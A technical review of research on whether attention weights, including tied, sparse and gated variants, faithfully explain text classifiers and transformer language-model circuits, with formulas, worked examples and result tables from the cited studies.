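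| Dataset | Information: base | Information: residual | Information: tying | Probability: base | Probability: residual | Probability: tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 2.32 | 5.06 | 4.87 | 0.712 | 0.685 | 0.586 |
| AG News | 1.94 | 5.47 | 4.08 | 0.887 | 0.822 | 0.615 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.57 | 4.35 | 3.99 | 0.811 | 0.551 | 0.577 |
| IMDB | 2.46 | 5.00 | 5.19 | 0.625 | 0.609 | 0.533 |
| Anemia | 3.71 | 5.25 | 4.24 | 0.568 | 0.547 | 0.531 |

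Masked-word training also raised the information on every dataset, to between 3.66 and 4.02. The base model had evidently lost or overwritten much of what distinguished its input words, as the diagnosis predicted.

The residual model shows that keeping this information isn't enough. On SST, it preserved the most about the words, yet its average per-word probability hardly fell. The formula for its logits explains how both can happen:

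$$z_t = W e_t + W r_t + b$$

The first term comes from the word, but the LSTM can still add the same label signal to every position through $r_t$. Suppose there is no bias, the words of "a dull film" contribute 0, −0.6 and 0, and the LSTM adds −2 at every position. The logits are then −2, −2.6 and −2. Each state may identify its word perfectly, but all three predict the negative label, so shuffling the attention weights barely changes the output.

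Storing the word therefore does not stop the state from also carrying the label. The newsgroup posts are an exception, since the residual model's per-word probability fell sharply there. With dot-product attention, however, that probability was slightly higher than the base model's on four of the five datasets, including the newsgroup posts.

Tying works better because any label signal added to a state moves it away from its embedding and raises the penalty. A state can still carry such a signal, because the penalty depends on how far the state moves, while the effect on the logit also depends on the size of the classifier's weights $W$. If those weights are large, a small movement can change the logit a lot. Bastings and Filippova object more generally that attention weights describe one point in the computation, by which time the states may already contain information from other words.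 Tying reduces this mixing but doesn't remove it.

Tutek and Šnajder do not claim that their changes are sufficient. They warn that a single bad explanation can do harm when people use it to make decisions, and they call for datasets with human rationales, more complex models and human evaluation. They also describe faithful attention as attention that falls mostly on words a human reader would judge relevant, which is plausibility rather than faithfulness.

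### Deeper networks and later experiments

Adding layers made the original problem worse. With additive attention on IMDB, shuffling lowered the base model's F1 by 13.4 points with one LSTM layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three, although its F1 before shuffling stayed at about 88. The tied model's F1 fell by 43.3, 41.1 and 21.3 points. On SST, the base model's drop shrank from 5.0 points with one layer to 0.7 with three, and the tied model's from 18.0 to 13.9. Masked-word training gave erratic results, with drops of 6.6, 3.8 and 62.5 points on AG News. Tutek and Šnajder reused the settings they had chosen for one layer and call these results far from conclusive.

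A later, larger study, *Toward Practical Usage of the Attention Mechanism as a Tool for Interpretability* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2022), reports that tying changed F1 by −0.14 on average. Tutek's doctoral thesis on the same work, *Extending the recurrent neural network model for improved compositional modelling* (2022), explains that this is how much more F1 the tied models lost than untied ones when the attention weights were disturbed, not a loss of accuracy in normal use. The tied models' Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual label, also rose by 0.07. Unlike F1, the Brier score registers changes too small to flip a label.

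The thesis covers three kinds of recurrent network with one to three layers. Tying consistently increased mutual information, and its effect varied little between runs. The effect of masked-word training varied a lot, and it did not always help. To measure plausibility, Tutek used a lexicon of about 6,800 positive and negative words. The share of attention on lexicon words, calculated from the totals in the thesis, rose from 25% in the base models to 38% with tying on SST, and from 26% to 46% on IMDB. Lexicon words are not human rationales, because nobody marked them as the reason for a particular label.

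Concatenation raised the same share to 34% on SST and 38% on IMDB. Yet the thesis lists LSTMs with concatenation among the models whose predictions hardly depend on the attention weights. Concatenation made the heatmaps more plausible but little more faithful, because the highlighted words had not become much more important to the prediction.

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, tested whether the changes also help methods that score input words after training. They applied tying and the conicity penalty to a bidirectional LSTM and to DistilBERT, then compared the scores from DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and a SHAP variant of each. For the LSTM on SST, the average Pearson correlation between methods was 0.65 without a penalty, 0.86 with tying and 0.90 with the conicity penalty. On IMDB, tying raised it from 0.72 to 0.80, while the conicity penalty lowered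 it to 0.64. For DistilBERT, tying raised the correlation from 0.31 to 0.57 when classifying sentences as subjective or objective.

Jukić and colleagues conclude that unfaithful attention and disagreement between scoring methods probably have the same cause, the mixing of words in the hidden states. This is plausible, but the correlations might also have risen because the models became simpler. If a model only added up a fixed score for each word, several of these methods would agree exactly. Jukić and colleagues chose the strongest penalty that kept F1 within 3 points of the ordinary model on validation data, and on film reviews a model may be able to lose most of the benefit of context and still stay within that margin.

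### Attention over the inputs themselves

Three years before the debate about attention began, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, had built a model that avoids mixed states by design. It predicts diagnoses from a patient's medical record. Each visit $j$ is a vector $x_j$ of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures, and a linear layer turns it into an embedding $v_j = W_{\text{emb}}\,x_j$. The ordinary arrangement computes the states with a recurrent network and the weights with a simple one. RETAIN reverses this: two recurrent networks read the visits from latest to earliest and produce only the weights, which the model applies to the unmixed embeddings:

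$$c = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(\beta_j \odot v_j)$$

The attention weight $\alpha_j$ is a single number for the whole visit. The vector $\beta_j$ has one entry between −1 and 1 for each entry in the embedding, and $\odot$ multiplies $\beta_j$ and the embedding entry by entry. Context can therefore make part of a visit count more or less, or reverse its effect, but it cannot put the content of one visit into the vector of another.

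Because the rest of the model is linear up to the final logit, the contribution of code $k$ in visit $j$ has an exact formula:

$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\, W\big(\beta_j \odot W_{\text{emb}}[:,k]\big)\,x_{j,k}$$

Here $W_{\text{emb}}[:,k]$ is the embedding of that code. Adding up all the contributions and the bias gives the logit.

Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on predicting heart failure, with 3,884 patients who developed it and 28,903 who did not. RETAIN's AUC was 0.8705, and an ordinary recurrent network's was 0.8706. Given only counts of the codes, without their order, logistic regression reached 0.7900 and a small neural network reached 0.8256. Because the models without order did clearly worse, these results are better evidence than the film reviews that a model can keep its inputs separate and still use context. When Choi and colleagues reversed the order of one patient's visits,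 RETAIN's predicted risk fell from about 25% to 9%.

However, $\alpha_j$ alone does not explain the prediction. A visit with a large attention weight can contribute almost nothing if $\beta_j$ is near zero, and it can lower the predicted risk if the product with $W$ is negative. Choi and colleagues therefore display the contributions $\omega_{j,k}$.

Even these contributions describe the calculation only with the attention weights held fixed. When the researchers added two heart drugs to the patient's record, the drugs made negative contributions, but they also reduced the contributions of heart valve disease and cardiac dysrhythmia (an irregular heartbeat) in the last visit. Because a code also influences the weights of other codes, the total effect of adding or removing it can differ from its displayed contribution.

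Chrysostomou and Aletras took up both lines of work in a method they call task-scaling. They keep the encoder and multiply each position by an additional score $s$ that depends only on the word, not on its context:

$$c = \sum_t \alpha_t\, s_{w_t}\, h_t$$

In one of their three versions, inspired by RETAIN, a word's score is the dot product of its embedding with a second learned vector for that word. They tested the explanations by deleting the highest-ranked word from the input and counting how often the predicted label changed. With additive attention, deleting the word with the largest attention weight changed 8.4% of predictions in the ordinary models and 6.5% in this version. When they ranked words by attention weight times its gradient, deleting the top word changed 11.7% of predictions in the ordinary models and 13.5% in this version.

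The formula suggests why the two rankings moved in opposite directions. Each hidden state is now multiplied by $\alpha_t s_{w_t}$, so the attention weight alone leaves out more of the calculation than before. For a model with two labels, the gradient with respect to $\alpha_t$ is proportional to $s_{w_t} W h_t$. Multiplying this gradient by $\alpha_t$ gives the position's whole contribution to the logit, apart from the bias and a factor shared by all positions. A developer who adopted task-scaling but still displayed raw attention weights would have a slightly worse explanation than before.

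## Does sparse attention point to fewer decisive words?

Softmax gives every word in a text some share of the attention, so readers can't use a softmax heatmap to rule any word out. In a long review, hundreds of small shares can add up to a large part of the total, and readers have to decide how faint a word's shading must be before they ignore it. Sparse attention replaces softmax with a function that can set weights to exactly zero. The architecture of the encoder and classifier stays the same, and researchers hoped that the words with non-zero weights would form a short list of the words that decided the prediction.

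### Sparsemax

The best-known function of this kind comes from Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*. Sparsemax takes the scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and returns the nearest valid set of weights, that is, the nearest set with no negative entries and a sum of 1:

$$\text{sparsemax}(z) = \underset{p \in \Delta}{\text{argmin}}\ \lVert p - z \rVert^2$$

The set $\Delta$ of all valid weights is the probability simplex. For three words it is a triangle, and the points on its edges have at least one weight of zero. Projection finds the point in the simplex nearest to the scores, and for many scores that point lies on an edge.

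The solution has a simple form. Minimizing half the squared distance, with a multiplier $\tau$ for the condition that the weights add up to 1, gives $p_i - z_i + \tau = 0$ for every positive weight. Each positive weight is therefore its score minus the same number $\tau$. A position with a score below $\tau$ would get a negative weight, so it gets zero instead:

$$p_i = \max(z_i - \tau,\, 0)$$

If $k$ positions keep a positive weight, they are the $k$ highest-scoring ones, and their weights add up to 1 only if

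$$\tau = \frac{z_{(1)} + \dots + z_{(k)} - 1}{k}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ is the highest score, $z_{(2)}$ the next, and so on. To find $k$, the algorithm sorts the scores and takes the largest $k$ for which $1 + k z_{(k)} > z_{(1)} + \dots + z_{(k)}$. This condition means that the $k$-th score is still above the $\tau$ it would produce.

For the scores (1.0, 0.8, 0.1), the condition holds at $k=2$, since 1 + 1.6 is more than 1.8, but fails at $k=3$, since 1 + 0.3 is less than 1.9. So two positions get nonzero weight, $\tau$ is (1.8 − 1)/2 = 0.4, and the weights are (0.6, 0.4, 0). Softmax would give (0.45, 0.37, 0.18).

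When sparsemax gives a hidden state zero weight, removing that state from the attention layer doesn't change the other weights, the context vector or the prediction, because $\tau$ depends only on the scores of states with nonzero weight. A small change to the state's score has no effect either.

### Choosing how sparse

Sparsemax has no setting for the number of zeros. Two later functions add one. Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, proposed sparsegen, which also rewards weights for being large:

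$$\text{sparsegen}(z) = \underset{p \in \Delta}{\text{argmin}}\ \lVert p - g(z) \rVert^2 - \lambda \lVert p \rVert^2 = \text{sparsemax}\!\left(\frac{g(z)}{1-\lambda}\right)$$

Here $g$ transforms each score, and in the simplest version it leaves the scores unchanged. The parameter $\lambda$ must be below 1. Raising it stretches the differences between scores, which makes the weights sparser. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the highest score gets all the weight, and as it falls towards minus infinity, the weights become equal. One sentence in the paper swaps these two limits, but the formula clearly shows that they are as stated here.

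The other function, entmax, returns the attention weights that maximize the weighted average of the scores plus an entropy term, which is larger when the weights are more spread out. Its parameter sets the kind of entropy. A value of 1 gives softmax, 2 gives sparsemax, and the popular value of 1.5 lies in between. The table applies these functions to the example.

| Function | Score 1.0 | Score 0.8 | Score 0.1 |
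|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Sparsemax | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Sparsegen, λ = −3 | 0.425 | 0.375 | 0.20 |
| Sparsegen, λ = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Sparsegen, λ = 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Sparse attention doesn't reduce accuracy much. Martins and Astudillo measured accuracy on the SNLI sentence pairs at 82.20% with sparsemax, 82.08% with softmax and 80.99% without attention. Laha and colleagues obtained BLEU scores (overlap with a reference translation, out of 100) for French to English translation of 37.27 with sparsegen, 36.73 with sparsemax and 36.38 with softmax. From English to French, softmax was slightly ahead, with 36.00 against 35.78 for both sparse functions.

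The early evidence for interpretability was much weaker. Martins and Astudillo showed four sentence pairs that their model classified correctly. In one, the first sentence describes a girl in a pink coat and the second puts her in a blue jacket. The non-zero weights fell on "a pink coat" and on "yellow", which describes her toy golf club. Laha and colleagues treated their heatmaps as more interpretable only because they had fewer active cells. Neither group tested whether the highlighted words had decided the output.

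### What a zero does not rule out

A zero attention weight applies to a hidden state, and the content of the word at that position may still have reached the prediction through another state. Suppose the words of "a dull film" contribute scores of 0, −2.6 and 0 on their own, and the encoder adds 80% of each state's score to the next. The states' scores are then 0, −2.6 and −2.08. If sparse attention puts all its weight on the last state, the total score is −2.08 and the probability that the review is good is 0.11. The heatmap highlights only "film" and shows a weight of exactly zero on "dull", even though deleting "dull" would raise the probability to 0.5.

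Softmax has the same fault, but its heatmap would at least leave some shading on "dull". The sparse one excludes the decisive word altogether.

Some models avoid this by selecting words before encoding them. One network reads the text and decides whether to keep or drop each word, and a second network classifies the text from the kept words alone. The classifier never encodes a dropped word, but that word can still influence the result through the selector, which has read it. For example, the selector could keep "film" whenever "dull" comes before it and keep "a" otherwise, and the classifier could learn to predict the label from which word was kept.

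Such selectors are harder to train because they sample their choices at random. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) compared two of them with attention models. On SST, the Bernoulli model, which samples on-or-off choices, reached 81.99% accuracy, compared with 86.16% for an LSTM with softmax attention and 82.54% for a linear model that only counts words. The newer HardKuma model, which samples from a smoother distribution, reached 84.13%. Sparsemax attention over LSTM states reached 86.27%, but a zero weight on a state doesn't guarantee that the word at that position had no effect on the prediction.

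### How much the hidden states mix

Whether the missing guarantee matters depends on how far the hidden states mix their inputs in practice. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, examined this on IMDB, SST and a two-topic set of newsgroup posts. They used a bidirectional LSTM and a small transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer. (Making attention sparse throughout a language model, in order to trace its circuits, is a different use of the idea.)

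For each hidden state, they measured how much a small change in each word's embedding would change the state's length. They scaled these influences to add up to 1, computed their entropy, and divided it by the maximum possible for a text with that many words. The result is 0 if only one word influences the state's length and 1 if all words influence it equally.

| Model | IMDB | Newsgroups | SST |
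|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| LSTM, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

In a 200-word review, a state would have an entropy of 0.72 if about 45 words influenced it equally and the others had no influence. A non-zero weight on such a state therefore does not single out a word. This is the study's most dependable result because it doesn't rely on comparing attention with another explanation method. It also shows that sparsemax does little to separate the states, although the entropy fell slightly in five of the six cases.

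Meister and colleagues suggest that sparse attention may make models mix their inputs more, but the table doesn't support this. They base the idea partly on an experiment that forced a model's attention away from its usual weights. With the rest of the LSTM frozen, accuracy on IMDB was 76%. A whole new model trained with equally unusual weights reached 90%, the same as the ordinary model. They infer that the new model had stored its information at different positions, and that a model pushed towards sparse attention might do the same.

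They also asked whether sparse attention makes the prediction depend on fewer words. Across their models, the gradient and leave-one-out scores were spread widely over the input words, so no small set of decisive words emerged. They also correlated the sparsegen parameter $\lambda$ with the entropy of the gradient scores. All six correlations were negative, from −0.409 for the transformer on the newsgroup posts to −0.935 for the LSTM on IMDB. They interpret this to mean that entropy increases with sparsity.

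The numbers imply the opposite. A larger $\lambda$ gives sparser attention, as the paper explains, so a negative correlation means that influence became more concentrated as attention became sparser. The version that Meister and colleagues published at the ACL conference has the same table, interpretation and statement about $\lambda$. A sign error in the table or a reversed $\lambda$ in the calculation would explain the mismatch. If the table is correct as printed, it is evidence in favour of sparse attention. Neither direction is safe to cite until someone recalculates the correlation, but the finding that influence stays widely spread does not depend on the sign.

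### A falling correlation and its ceiling

The most damaging result for sparse attention seems to be on IMDB, where the correlation between attention weights and the importance of the input words fell as Meister and colleagues increased $\lambda$. They suggest that sparsity, if anything, makes attention a less faithful explanation.

Their statistic makes this hard to conclude. They used Kendall's τ-b, a version of Kendall's τ that adjusts for ties. (This τ has nothing to do with the threshold in sparsemax.) It takes all pairs of words, subtracts the pairs that the two rankings order differently from those they order alike, and divides by the geometric mean of the numbers of untied pairs in each ranking. Sparse attention ties most words at zero, while gradients hardly ever produce ties. If $U$ of the $N$ pairs have different attention weights, and the gradients have no ties, the highest possible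 value is

$$\tau_b^{\max} = \frac{U}{\sqrt{U \cdot N}} = \sqrt{\frac{U}{N}}$$

A 200-word review has 19,900 pairs of words. If ten words have distinct non-zero weights and the rest have zero weight, 1,945 pairs are untied and τ-b cannot exceed 0.31. If a single word has all the attention and is the most important word in the review, τ-b is only 0.10. The correlation would therefore tend to fall as sparsity rises, even if the most important words still received the attention.

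Ties instead raise the correlation when attention is compared with the importance of the hidden states. With sparsemax, the LSTM's attention correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the importance of its states on all three datasets, compared with 0.49 to 0.80 with softmax. But a state with zero weight in a sparsemax model also has zero influence, so the two rankings are tied in the same places. A correlation near 1 mostly reflects this agreement, which the sparsemax formula guarantees. In the ten-word example, τ-b would be 0.95 even if attention ranked the ten states with nonzero weight in reverse order of importance.

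The direct comparisons of softmax and sparsemax are mixed. Across two models, three datasets and two importance measures, switching from softmax to sparsemax lowered the correlation with the input words in seven cases and raised it in five. The transformer's correlation with gradients fell from 0.67 to 0.44 on IMDB, while the LSTM's rose from 0.25 to 0.45 on SST despite the ceiling. So the study gives good reason to doubt that a sparse heatmap is a short list of decisive words, but it doesn't establish that sparse attention is less faithful than softmax.

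Meister and colleagues also give no accuracies for their sparse models, so readers can't tell whether sparsity lowered accuracy. Their baseline LSTM reached 90% on IMDB, 91% on the newsgroup posts and 82% on SST, and their baseline transformer reached 89%, 91% and 79%.

### A guessing game

Treviso and Martins came to a more favourable view with a different test, a game with three players. A classifier makes a prediction. An explainer picks a few words from the text and sends them, in no order, to a "layperson", usually a linear model that only counts words. The layperson then guesses the classifier's prediction from those words. The score is the share of texts for which the guess matches the prediction, whether or not the prediction was right.

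They played it on SST, IMDB, AG News articles, Yelp reviews and SNLI. On SNLI, the layperson also saw the whole second sentence, and the message came only from the first. Except for the word selectors, the classifiers were bidirectional LSTMs with one attention layer. Sparsemax's accuracy was within half a percentage point of softmax's on every dataset, for example 91.52% against 91.79% on IMDB and 78.78% against 78.34% on SNLI.

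The table shows success rates in percent. "Top" messages had a fixed maximum length of between four and ten words, depending on the dataset.

| Classifier | Message | SST | IMDB | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Random words | 69.41 | 67.30 | 92.38 | 58.27 | 75.83 |
| Softmax | Top gradients | 79.35 | 86.30 | 96.49 | 70.54 | 76.74 |
| Softmax | Top attention | 84.18 | 93.06 | 97.59 | 81.00 | 78.66 |
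| Sparsemax | Top attention | 85.23 | 93.34 | 95.92 | 82.50 | 82.89 |
| Sparsemax | All non-zero words | 85.23 | 93.24 | 95.92 | 83.55 | 82.04 |
| HardKuma | Selected words | 85.17 | 94.72 | 97.11 | 87.39 | 74.98 |

Sparsemax did better than softmax on four of the five datasets. However, Treviso and Martins warn that success rates are comparable only between explainers of the same classifier, and the sparsemax and softmax models are different classifiers. Some classifiers are easier to guess than others whatever the message contains. Within the softmax classifier, attention clearly beat gradients, but that supports attention in general. Within the sparsemax classifier, sending every word with a non-zero weight did no better overall than sending the top few. Sparsity's advantage here is convenience, because the model sets the length of each message itself, averaging 2.6 words on SST and 12.9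 on IMDB.

A message can also score well on the test by including words that the classifier did not use. If a review contains "dull", "tedious" and "waste", any of the three lets the layperson guess "negative", even if the classifier relied on only one of them. On AG News, ten random words gave a success rate of 92%. Treviso and Martins treat success in the game as a criterion of plausibility. They argue separately for faithfulness, on the grounds that attention takes part in the decision it explains. This is true of the attention on hidden states, but the message contains only words, not the hidden states.

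Both studies can be right, because the highlighted words may help someone else guess the classifier's prediction, as the game requires, even if the classifier also uses many other words. The gradients of Meister and colleagues measure which words the classifier uses.

In a further experiment, two human annotators replaced the machine layperson and saw the message as a cloud of words, for 200 texts each from IMDB and SNLI. On the SNLI texts, the machine layperson had correctly guessed the model's predictions from its top four words 88.0% of the time for sparsemax and 76.5% for softmax. The annotators guessed correctly 68.25% of the time for sparsemax and 72.0% for softmax. On IMDB, their scores were almost equal, at 89.0% and 89.25%. Sparse attention therefore helped the trained layperson on SNLI but did not help people.

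Treviso and Martins also trained an explainer and a layperson together to win the game. To keep them from agreeing on a secret code, they banned very common words from the messages and often hid the classifier's prediction from the explainer. People guessed correctly from this explainer's messages in 96.75% of cases on IMDB, the best result of all. On SNLI, the gap between people and the machine layperson was extreme, with people guessing correctly in only 58.0% of cases and the machine in 93.5%.

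### Attention and a known relevant segment

In text, nobody knows for certain which words a correct prediction had to depend on. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) built an image task where the relevant part of the input is known. Each example is a mosaic of nine small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. One photograph, the foreground segment, shows a car, a plane or a bird and determines the label. The other eight come from seven other categories and don't affect the label. The training data include the label but not the position of the foreground segment.

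A focus network scores each segment separately, an attention function turns the scores into weights, and a second network classifies the weighted average. One version of the model averages the raw images, and the other averages the features from the focus network's sixth layer. No segment's vector can contain information from another segment, so the main objection to sparse attention over LSTM states does not apply. Pandey and colleagues counted how often the foreground segment had the highest score. The table gives this "correct focus" and the accuracy, both as percentages averaged over three runs. It also gives the number of segments whose weight exceeded 0.01.

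| Method | Raw: accuracy | Raw: correct focus | Raw: segments | Features: accuracy | Features: correct focus | Features: segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.04 | 79.77 | 4.2 | 95.12 | 86.21 | 4.7 |
| Entropy penalty | 94.76 | 79.97 | 3.5 | 95.39 | 83.64 | 3.6 |
| Sparsemax | 95.80 | 91.43 | 1.9 | 94.23 | 85.54 | 2.5 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.17 | 91.07 | 2.6 | 95.07 | 91.34 | 4.8 |
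| Hard attention | 92.13 | 87.63 | 1.3 | 74.45 | 86.50 | 1.5 |

With raw images, sparsemax improved the focus by almost 12 points without reducing accuracy. This is the best evidence that sparse attention can point to the right place. The gain disappeared when the model averaged features. On a simpler artificial dataset, where each segment was two numbers, sparsemax and softmax were within a point of each other in both versions.

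Sparsity may not be the cause of the gain. The entropy penalty, a training term that pushes the weights towards a few segments, reduced the number of active segments without improving the focus on raw images. Spherical softmax, which squares the scores and divides each square by the sum of the squares, had the best focus on features but spread its weight over as many segments as softmax did. Hard attention, which passes a single segment to the classifier, was the sparsest method and lost accuracy in both versions. On the artificial data, it picked the foreground segment in only about 12% of cases with raw segments, yet classified 97% of the mosaics correctly.

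Pandey and colleagues used small artificial examples to show how a model can be accurate and still focus on the wrong segment. A powerful classifier may be able to predict the label from an even average of all the segments, so the focus network never has to learn. A linear focus network may also be unable to separate foreground from background, and the classifier then learns to compensate for the focus network's mistakes.

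In another example with three classes, the focus network scored the foreground above the background for classes 1 and 3 but below it for class 2. The classifier therefore received mostly background from class 2 mosaics and learned to predict class 2 when it did. The model was 100% accurate, but its focus was correct in only about 67% of cases. The foreground segment of a class 2 mosaic gets hardly any weight, yet the prediction depends on it, because a class 1 segment in its place would draw the attention and change the prediction. If such a model used sparsemax, it could give the class 2 foreground segment a weight of exactly zero, and its heatmap could highlight only segments unrelated to the label.

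## Does sparse attention make transformer circuits easier to trace?

Researchers put sparse attention into text classifiers to get a short list of decisive words. Recent work on language models instead uses it to find out which positions, heads and layers pass information to which others.

In a transformer language model, each attention head lets a position draw on itself and all earlier positions. An attention edge is one such link through one head. On a text of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), each head has 2,080 possible edges, so GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 144 heads, has about 300,000. A circuit is a set of components that is enough to produce a particular behaviour, such as copying a name from earlier in the sentence. The components may be edges, heads or MLPs, the layers between attention steps that process each position separately. Softmax gives every edge a nonzero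 weight, so any of the 300,000 could belong to a circuit.

### A gate on every edge

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, took trained language models and trained them further with a gate on every edge. At each position, a head computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ from the hidden state. The output at position $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i^\top k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad A_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)\big)$$

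The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are the usual softmax weights, and $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The gate $A_{ij}$ is either 0 or 1. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the dot product of query and key into the probability that the gate is open. If the gate is closed, the value from position $j$ can't reach position $i$ through that head.

The softmax comes before the gates, so positions behind closed gates still count in its denominator. Suppose that in GPT-2, where $d$ is 64, the dot product is 8 for one position and −8 for nine others. The first gate is then almost certainly open and the others almost certainly closed, and the open edge has a weight of 0.45. If the nine dot products fall to −16, their gates stay closed, but the weight of the open edge rises to 0.69. A closed gate therefore blocks a position's content but not all of its influence on the head. With sparsemax, a position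 with zero weight has no such influence.

To keep the model's predictions close to the original, Draye and colleagues minimize the expected number of open gates under a limit on the language-modelling loss:

$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\big[|A_l|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CE} \le \tau$$

Here $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$, CE is the cross-entropy loss for next-token prediction, and $\tau$ is the highest loss allowed. Training automatically gives more weight to better prediction when the loss is above $\tau$ and to closing gates when it is below.

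| Model | Parameters | Text length | Original loss | Final loss | Open edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 64 tokens | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo | 7 billion | 512 tokens | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

The paper describes the original loss as retained, which is a slight overstatement because the loss limits were 3.50 for GPT-2 and 2.29 for OLMo. The typical probability of the correct next token (the geometric mean) fell by about 2% for GPT-2 and 5% for OLMo. These drops are still small given that more than 99.5% of the edges were closed, and OLMo's benchmark results stayed close to the original. In a preliminary test, a one-billion-parameter Llama model found a fact hidden in a long text 91.9% of the time with sparse attention and 91.8% without.

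The percentages understate how hard the larger model is to trace. For GPT-2, 0.22% is about five edges per head on a 64-token text, or nine if the percentage also counts links to later positions, which no head can use. For OLMo, 0.44% is at least 570 edges per head on a 512-token text, and the model has 1,024 heads.

### Circuit size before and after

Draye and colleagues measured circuits with activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal activity during a run. In one prompt, demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13, and the model should complete the second year with a number above 63. A corrupted copy has 1301 instead of 1363. The researchers replaced the activity of one head or edge with its activity on the corrupted prompt and recorded how much the model's preference for correct answers fell. They ranked all components this way, kept the top ones, froze the rest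 at zero or an average value, and looked for the smallest set that preserved 90% of the preference.

On a copying task, ordinary GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed 9. The other tasks included completing "Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to" and, for OLMo, naming an argument in a function's documentation. On these other tasks, the ordinary models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads and 5.4 to 97 times as many edges as the sparse models' circuits.

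These results come from interventions, so they are stronger evidence than a clean-looking attention heatmap. But some of the drop in edges was inevitable, because sparse GPT-2 has only about one edge for every 450 in the original. The number of heads is less affected by this, although several heads in the sparse model are almost inactive.

The search method may also exaggerate the difference. If two heads in the ordinary model can do the same job, patching either one alone changes little, so both may rank too low. The search then adds many less useful heads before it reaches them. Sparse training may remove such duplicates, which would improve the ranking without changing how many heads the task requires.

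The smaller circuits also differ from those in the original model. When Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads before and after sparse training, only 40% to 50% were the same. For edges in matching heads, the overlap was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly paired heads. They consider the differences expected, because the training is meant to reorganize the computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, names the need to fine-tune a trained model as the main limitation of this approach. For anyone who wants to explain a model already in use, the change in circuits is a bigger problem than the need for fine-tuning. A developer could avoid this problem by deploying the sparse model.

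### From edges to words

Some of the most readable examples rest on inspecting attention patterns. Draye and colleagues trained two small transformers, one ordinary and one with sparse attention, to add two-digit numbers. In the ordinary model, attention spreads over many positions. In the sparse model, each digit of the answer attends to the digits it has to add, and the next layer attends to the carry only when there is one. This looks like the method children learn at school, but the pattern alone does not prove that the model adds that way.

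For GPT-2, they also used a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained network that rewrites the outputs of the MLPs as a small number of active features. They then calculated how much each attention edge contributes to one feature's effect on another. The calculation is a linear approximation that holds the attention weights fixed, so it is not an intervention either. On average, accounting for 90% of an effect took 16.1 times as many edges and 3.4 times as many heads in the ordinary model as in the sparse one.

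One example is the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", which the model completes with "small". In the sparse model, five edges from the position of "large" to the end of the prompt carry 80% of the effect that features related to "large" have on the answer. In the ordinary model, it takes more than forty heads to carry the same share.

A heatmap of those five edges would highlight only "large", although the answer also depends on "opposite". Draye and colleagues found that features related to "opposite" help determine the keys at the position of "large". Information about "opposite" must therefore have reached that position in an earlier layer. The five edges correctly show where the last step gets its information, but they don't show which words of the prompt matter most.

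A hidden state can combine information from many words even when attention has very few edges. If every position reads from one other position in each layer, the number of words that can influence a hidden state can double with each layer. After six layers it can reach 64, the full length of the text in the GPT-2 experiment. Sparse GPT-2 has 12 layers, with roughly one or two open edges per position in each, so its later states could in principle depend on every earlier word. Real circuits may mix words far less than this. Measuring how strongly each word affects each state, as Meister and colleagues did for text classifiers, would show how much they mix.

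An edge missing from one head may also still be present in others. *When Should Graph Attention Be Sparse?* (2026) examines networks in which the nodes of a graph attend to their neighbours. In one of these networks, 39% to 46% of the individual attention weights were exactly zero, but only 0.1% to 0.3% of the graph's edges had zero weight in every head, so an edge dropped by one head was usually kept by another. Language models may divide the work between heads differently, but it is still necessary to check every head before concluding that one position sends nothing directly to another. Even then, information could pass between them through a third position.

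### Sparse weights instead of sparse attention

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made the model's parameters sparse instead of its attention weights. Parameters are learned in training and then fixed, whereas attention weights are computed afresh for each text. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one parameter in 1,000 was non-zero, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace.

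The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, for example a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, a pruning algorithm learned which parts of the model it could freeze at their average activity while reaching a target loss. The remaining circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit from the full model severely damaged its performance on the task, which supported the result.

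Gao and colleagues also interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. In the circuit for closing strings, two neurons in the first MLP detect an opening quotation mark and its type. A later attention head attends to the mark and copies its type to the end of the text. A heatmap of this head's attention would correctly highlight the opening mark.

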